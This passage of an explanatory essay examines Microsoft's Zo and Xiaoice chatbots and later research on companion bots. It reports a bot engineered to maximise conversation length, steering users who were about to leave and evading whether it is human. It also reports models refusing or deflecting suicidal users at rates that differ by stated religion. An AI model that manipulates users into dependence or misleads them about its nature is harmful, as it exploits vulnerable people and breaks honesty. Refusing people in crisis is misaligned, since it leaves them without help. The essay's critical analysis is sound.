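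Microsoft defended Zo only through company statements and unnamed spokespeople. Lili Cheng does not appear to have commented on the bot in public, apart from a passing reference in her signed 2018 post. The launch feature quotes her only about the Bot Framework, and the podcast that Bruner introduced came out before Zo.

Microsoft closed Zo in 2019. It does not seem to have given a public reason, so it is unclear whether the complaints about the filter contributed to the decision.

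### Refusals in current models

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a much larger version of Quartz's bullying test. They took 654 Reddit posts by people expressing suicidal thoughts and added a sentence such as "I'm Muslim." to the start of each. They gave the posts, with and without the sentence, to six language models of different ages and sizes. Another model judged whether each response was a refusal, a category that included merely referring the writer to someone else or offering generic reassurance.

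| Model | No identity stated | "I'm Christian." | "I'm Muslim." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 9.8% | 17.4% |

Four of the six models rarely refused anyone, and Gemini-3.8-Flash, a 2026 model, refused Muslims no more often than other people. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, had a large gap between Muslims and Christians, which looks more like Zo's behaviour. But the researchers tested averages for marginalised and majority groups, not this pair. Llama-3.1-8B refused marginalised identities 13.5% of the time on average and majority ones 13.8%, and no model's marginalised average was more than 0.4 percentage points above its majority average. The gap between Muslims and Christians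 almost vanished when the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B detailed instructions, prepared with a clinician, for responding to people in crisis, with the model refusing 0.3% of the Muslim versions and 0.2% of the Christian ones.

Without those instructions, some models made a different mistake. They answered sympathetically but blamed the writer's distress on the identity, although none of the original posts had mentioned it. Goel and colleagues found that Gemini-3.8-Flash did this in 14.4% of responses to people who said they were immigrants and 1.1% of responses to Muslims.

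## Emotional engagement and users' attachment

In her TIME essay *Why You Shouldn’t Be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence*, Cheng started from the complaint that people had always had to adapt to technology, by learning commands or guessing the right search terms. She thought AI would make machines adapt to people instead.

In Cheng's view, software that understands language has to cope with people's feelings as well as with logic. She saw some of the most important moments in life, such as a date or a business negotiation, as emotional ones in which people speak vaguely because they are taking a social risk. In the talk that Micron posted in 2019, she similarly said that people "aren't binary" and described them as "messy."

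Cheng does say that AI should recognise when people do better on their own, and that it shouldn't help, record or interrupt them then. But her essay doesn't consider that people might come to depend on a machine that adapts to them so well.

In her 2018 interview with Intercom, Cheng told designers to decide what a bot is for. Some bots should give customers what they want as quickly as possible, while an entertainment site might prefer its users to "stick around and talk a lot". She presented this as an ordinary design choice, and said her team was intrigued by systems that could hold people's interest for longer. Xiaoice is meant to keep people talking, and the makers of such a bot have little incentive to help users finish quickly.

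### How Xiaoice keeps a conversation going

Zhou and colleagues wanted users to form long-term emotional connections with Xiaoice, partly through its persona. They designed the persona as an 18-year-old girl who is always reliable and affectionate, and very knowledgeable without showing off. They admit that no real person has such a "perfect" personality.

The program handles a typed message in roughly five steps:

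1. It rewrites the message so that it makes sense by itself. If the user says "I don't like him", it replaces "him" with the name of the singer they were discussing.
2. It labels the user's topic, intention, opinion and emotion, and tracks how the emotion changes. If it recognises the account, it adds a profile with the user's age, gender, interests, occupation and personality.
3. It produces a matching set of labels for the reply, so that the reply suits both the user's mood and Xiaoice's persona.
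4. It chooses between general conversation and one of its skills. A very negative message can set off "Comforting Me for 33 Days", which had started in more than 50 million sessions by the time of the paper.
5. In general conversation, it collects possible replies, including up to 400 from a store of earlier conversations. It ranks them and picks at random from those that score above a threshold.

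The ranking of replies matters most to the dispute about attachment. The developers trained it on replies labelled 0, 1 or 2. A 0 was likely to end the conversation, a 1 would probably keep it going, and a 2 was empathetic and likely to drive it forward. In one of their examples, a user complains of a stomach ache. Asking whether the user has been drinking hot water gets a 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets a 2. The second reply is warmer, but it also invites the user to keep chatting, and the labels don't measure these qualities separately.

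Xiaoice also looks for signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "go on", and may then change the subject. In one conversation, a user said he was bored and later that he was going to bed. Xiaoice told him to go ahead and added that it would see its favourite singer in its dreams. When he asked about the singer, Xiaoice mentioned a song and offered to send it. The developers say Xiaoice introduced the new topic because the user showed signs of being about to leave.

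They model all this as a Markov decision process, in which a program repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a reward. The situation is the conversation so far, the action is a skill or a reply, and the reward comes from the user's response. The aim is to maximise expected conversation-turns per session (CPS).

Xiaoice's developers wrote many of its rules by hand, so an algorithm did not learn to hold people's attention entirely by itself. They concede that it "remains to be proved" whether the single mathematical model is effective for building such systems. They mostly improved Xiaoice through A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. To decide whether a feature was an improvement, they compared CPS and the number of active users, which means they selected for longer conversations one feature at a time.

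### What CPS measures

A turn is one message from the user and one reply from the bot. If there are N sessions and T₁, T₂ and so on are the numbers of turns in each, then:

CPS = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N) / N

Suppose one person asks about the weather and leaves after 4 turns, another jokes with the bot for 5, and a third talks about a breakup for 60. The CPS is 69 divided by 3, or 23, which is also Xiaoice's reported average, but none of the three conversations was close to that length. The developers published averages and a few extreme cases but not the distribution of session lengths, so we can infer little about a typical user from the average.

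Microsoft calculated the average conversation length from millions of active users' conversations, usually over one to six months. The long period was meant to prevent a bot from scoring well through tricks. A bot that keeps replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong one conversation, but few people will come back to it.

Zhou and colleagues also say that Xiaoice's 23 turns beat human conversation, which averaged 9 turns in their own user study, but they give no details of the study. Fewer turns also don't imply a worse relationship, since friends can settle where to have dinner in 4 turns or in 30.

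Xiaoice's reported average of 23 conversation turns per session has been oddly stable. Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group behind Xiaoice, gave that figure in January 2016 in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot*. Zhou and colleagues list 19 for the version in use at the time and 23 for each of the next three. Li Di, Xiaoice's chief executive, was still quoting 23 in 2021. The average may have levelled off, but by then the company may also have been repeating the figure as a slogan.

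The developers' own evidence suggests that longer sessions and stronger bonds don't necessarily go together. When they tested the mood-modelling system on Weibo, CPS did not change significantly, but active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. They credit the system with strengthening users' emotional connections, but the paper doesn't give a corresponding figure for users without it, so some of the growth may have had other causes.

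Microsoft treated very long conversations as achievements. In December 2016 it announced that Zo held the company's record, with 1,229 turns over 9 hours and 53 minutes, or about one turn every 29 seconds. More than 5,000 of Zo's first 100,000 or so users had talked to it for over an hour.

Zhou and colleagues later reported an American conversation of 2,791 turns over 23 hours and 43 minutes, presumably with Zo too, since Tay was online for only about 16 hours. The Chinese record was 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. The developers checked that the users in these cases were human. They also say they limited each session to 30 minutes to force people to take small breaks for their health. Either the records date from before the limit or people carried on after the breaks.

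We can't tell from these numbers why someone kept talking. In one of the paper's long conversations, a woman who has recently broken up with her boyfriend tells Xiaoice that she is glad it is there. In another, the user calls Xiaoice stupid, a liar and a rogue, and is plainly having fun. Someone who could not bear to stop talking would raise the average in the same way. To distinguish comfort and amusement from dependence, Microsoft would have needed to know whether users were losing sleep, seeing less of their friends or trying to cut down.

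### What users said

Microsoft reported in 2018 that Xiaoice's fans had sent so many cards and gifts that its team set aside an office in Beijing to display them. Some fans wrote love letters. Five students ordered six meals at a restaurant, hoping Xiaoice would join them. It is hard to know how seriously to take these gestures, because fans also send gifts to fictional characters and some of them are joking.

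Zhou and colleagues follow one man over about two months. He began by testing what Xiaoice could do. After seven weeks he was talking to it almost every day, and two weeks later he preferred it whenever he needed someone to talk to. The developers present this as an example of success. In his first session he asked whether Xiaoice was human, and it answered that he would find out by chatting with it more. Zhou and colleagues also write in the same paper that developers should "never confuse users" about whether they are talking to a machine.

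Chen interviewed two users for an August 2021 article in the Hong Kong Free Press, a year after Xiaoice left Microsoft. By then, users could create a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend on the system. Melissa, a 26-year-old human resources manager in Beijing, created one after breaking up with a partner who had cheated on her. "XiaoIce will never betray me," she said. She also said it relieved a lot of pressure, and that therapy was expensive and did not always work.

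Laura, a 20-year-old student, fell in love with her virtual boyfriend and struggled to let go. She longed for him at night and took months to accept that no real person was talking to her. Both women were attached to the bot by the definitions used here, but only Laura described anything like emotional dependence. We can't tell from these anecdotes which woman's experience was more common.

### The defence and the objection

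Microsoft's defence was that human friends are not always available. Wang wrote in Nautilus that conversations with Xiaoice peaked close to midnight, "when people can feel most alone". People sent it small complaints and pointless questions that they might not have wanted to bother a friend with. Li similarly told Chen that having Xiaoice was "always better than lying in bed staring at the ceiling".

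Whether the bot helps depends on what it replaces. It is reasonable to defend it as company for someone who really has nobody to talk to at midnight. But without it, a user lying awake would often have fallen asleep, and some users would have called a friend.

The objection is that the company profits from an attachment it designed. Danit Gal, an AI ethics expert at the University of Cambridge, told Chen that users "trick" themselves into thinking a system without feelings returns theirs. She also said their conversations give the developers a lot of intimate data. Xiaoice's virtual partners had an "intimacy" level measured in hearts, and users unlocked new features with points they collected by interacting.

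Microsoft already had a commercial interest in its chatbots before Xiaoice left the company. According to Zhou and colleagues, the Japanese bot Rinna could send people a grocery store's coupons when it detected a need in conversation. Its conversion rate, the share of offers people acted on, was much higher than that of coupon markets or advertising campaigns. The paper presents this as a promising new line of business. Microsoft also objected to Zo's offensive replies partly because they would put people off chatting.

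The developers did warn that users might become addicted, or might harm themselves by talking only to Xiaoice and cutting themselves off from other people. They believed the user should be in control unless the system detected possible harm. If someone tried to start a long conversation at 2 a.m., Xiaoice could suggest going to bed. They also wanted it to help people meet each other through group activities. These measures were sensible, and were the closest Xiaoice came to Cheng's idea of getting out of the way. But the paper reports no test of whether they reduced dependence, although it reports how several other features affected CPS.

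### Evidence from recent trials

The defence has some experimental support. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion bot made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching videos. In a further week-long study, they found that people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. This is good evidence for short-term comfort, which is mostly what Melissa described.

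In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI looked for effects over a longer period by having 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject). Participants sent more than 300,000 messages in total.

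The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to go with less emotional dependence. Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

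That last result is a correlation. The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation at random, but not how long people talked, and lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Still, the result is evidence against treating long sessions as a sign that a bot is doing its users good.

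Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the design itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In randomised trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but their attachment and their intention to seek AI company in future both grew. A month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

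This is the best evidence for the objection, because the researchers controlled how the bot behaved. It suggests that a company can design a bot to encourage attachment, and that people may keep coming back after it has stopped giving them much pleasure. But the average participant was not a lonely person with no one else to talk to, and the study lasted only a month, while some people used Xiaoice for years.

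### Rules on dependence

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Companies would have to assess users' dependence and step in if they saw signs of addiction. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not make replacing social contact a design goal. Xiaoice's 30-minute limit, if Microsoft applied it as described, was stricter than the two-hour reminder. Xiaoice's developers would have had more trouble assessing dependence, since CPS does not measure it.

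California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, relies more on disclosure. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a bot. The law would probably have helped Laura realise sooner that her boyfriend was virtual, but it does little for adults who know they are talking to a chatbot and still can't stop.

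### Microsoft's position now

Microsoft's position has changed greatly since it celebrated ten-hour conversations. In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, warned that treating AI as conscious would "create yet more dependence-related problems" (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is ‘Dangerous’*). That October he ruled out "simulated erotica", saying "That's just not a service we're going to provide" and adding that other companies would build it (Fortune, 2025).

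On September 14, 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own models, announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It focuses mainly on human control over very powerful AI. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) explains that the code limits the behaviour of Microsoft's in-house models. It would therefore not apply to Xiaoice, which is now a separate company.

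Microsoft's guide *Responsible AI* tells designers not to suggest that an AI has emotions, consciousness or social bonds, and warns that flattering language creates "false familiarity". Xiaoice could hardly have followed this advice. When the man in Zhou and colleagues' example asked whether it was an AI chatbot, it replied, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you."

Microsoft has also restricted what its customers can build. An older version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which covered businesses using OpenAI's models through Microsoft, prohibited chatbots that were erotic, romantic or "used for companionship purposes", which would have ruled out a bot like Xiaoice. Microsoft has since merged several of its customer codes into one with a different structure and wording, so the ban may no longer apply in that form.
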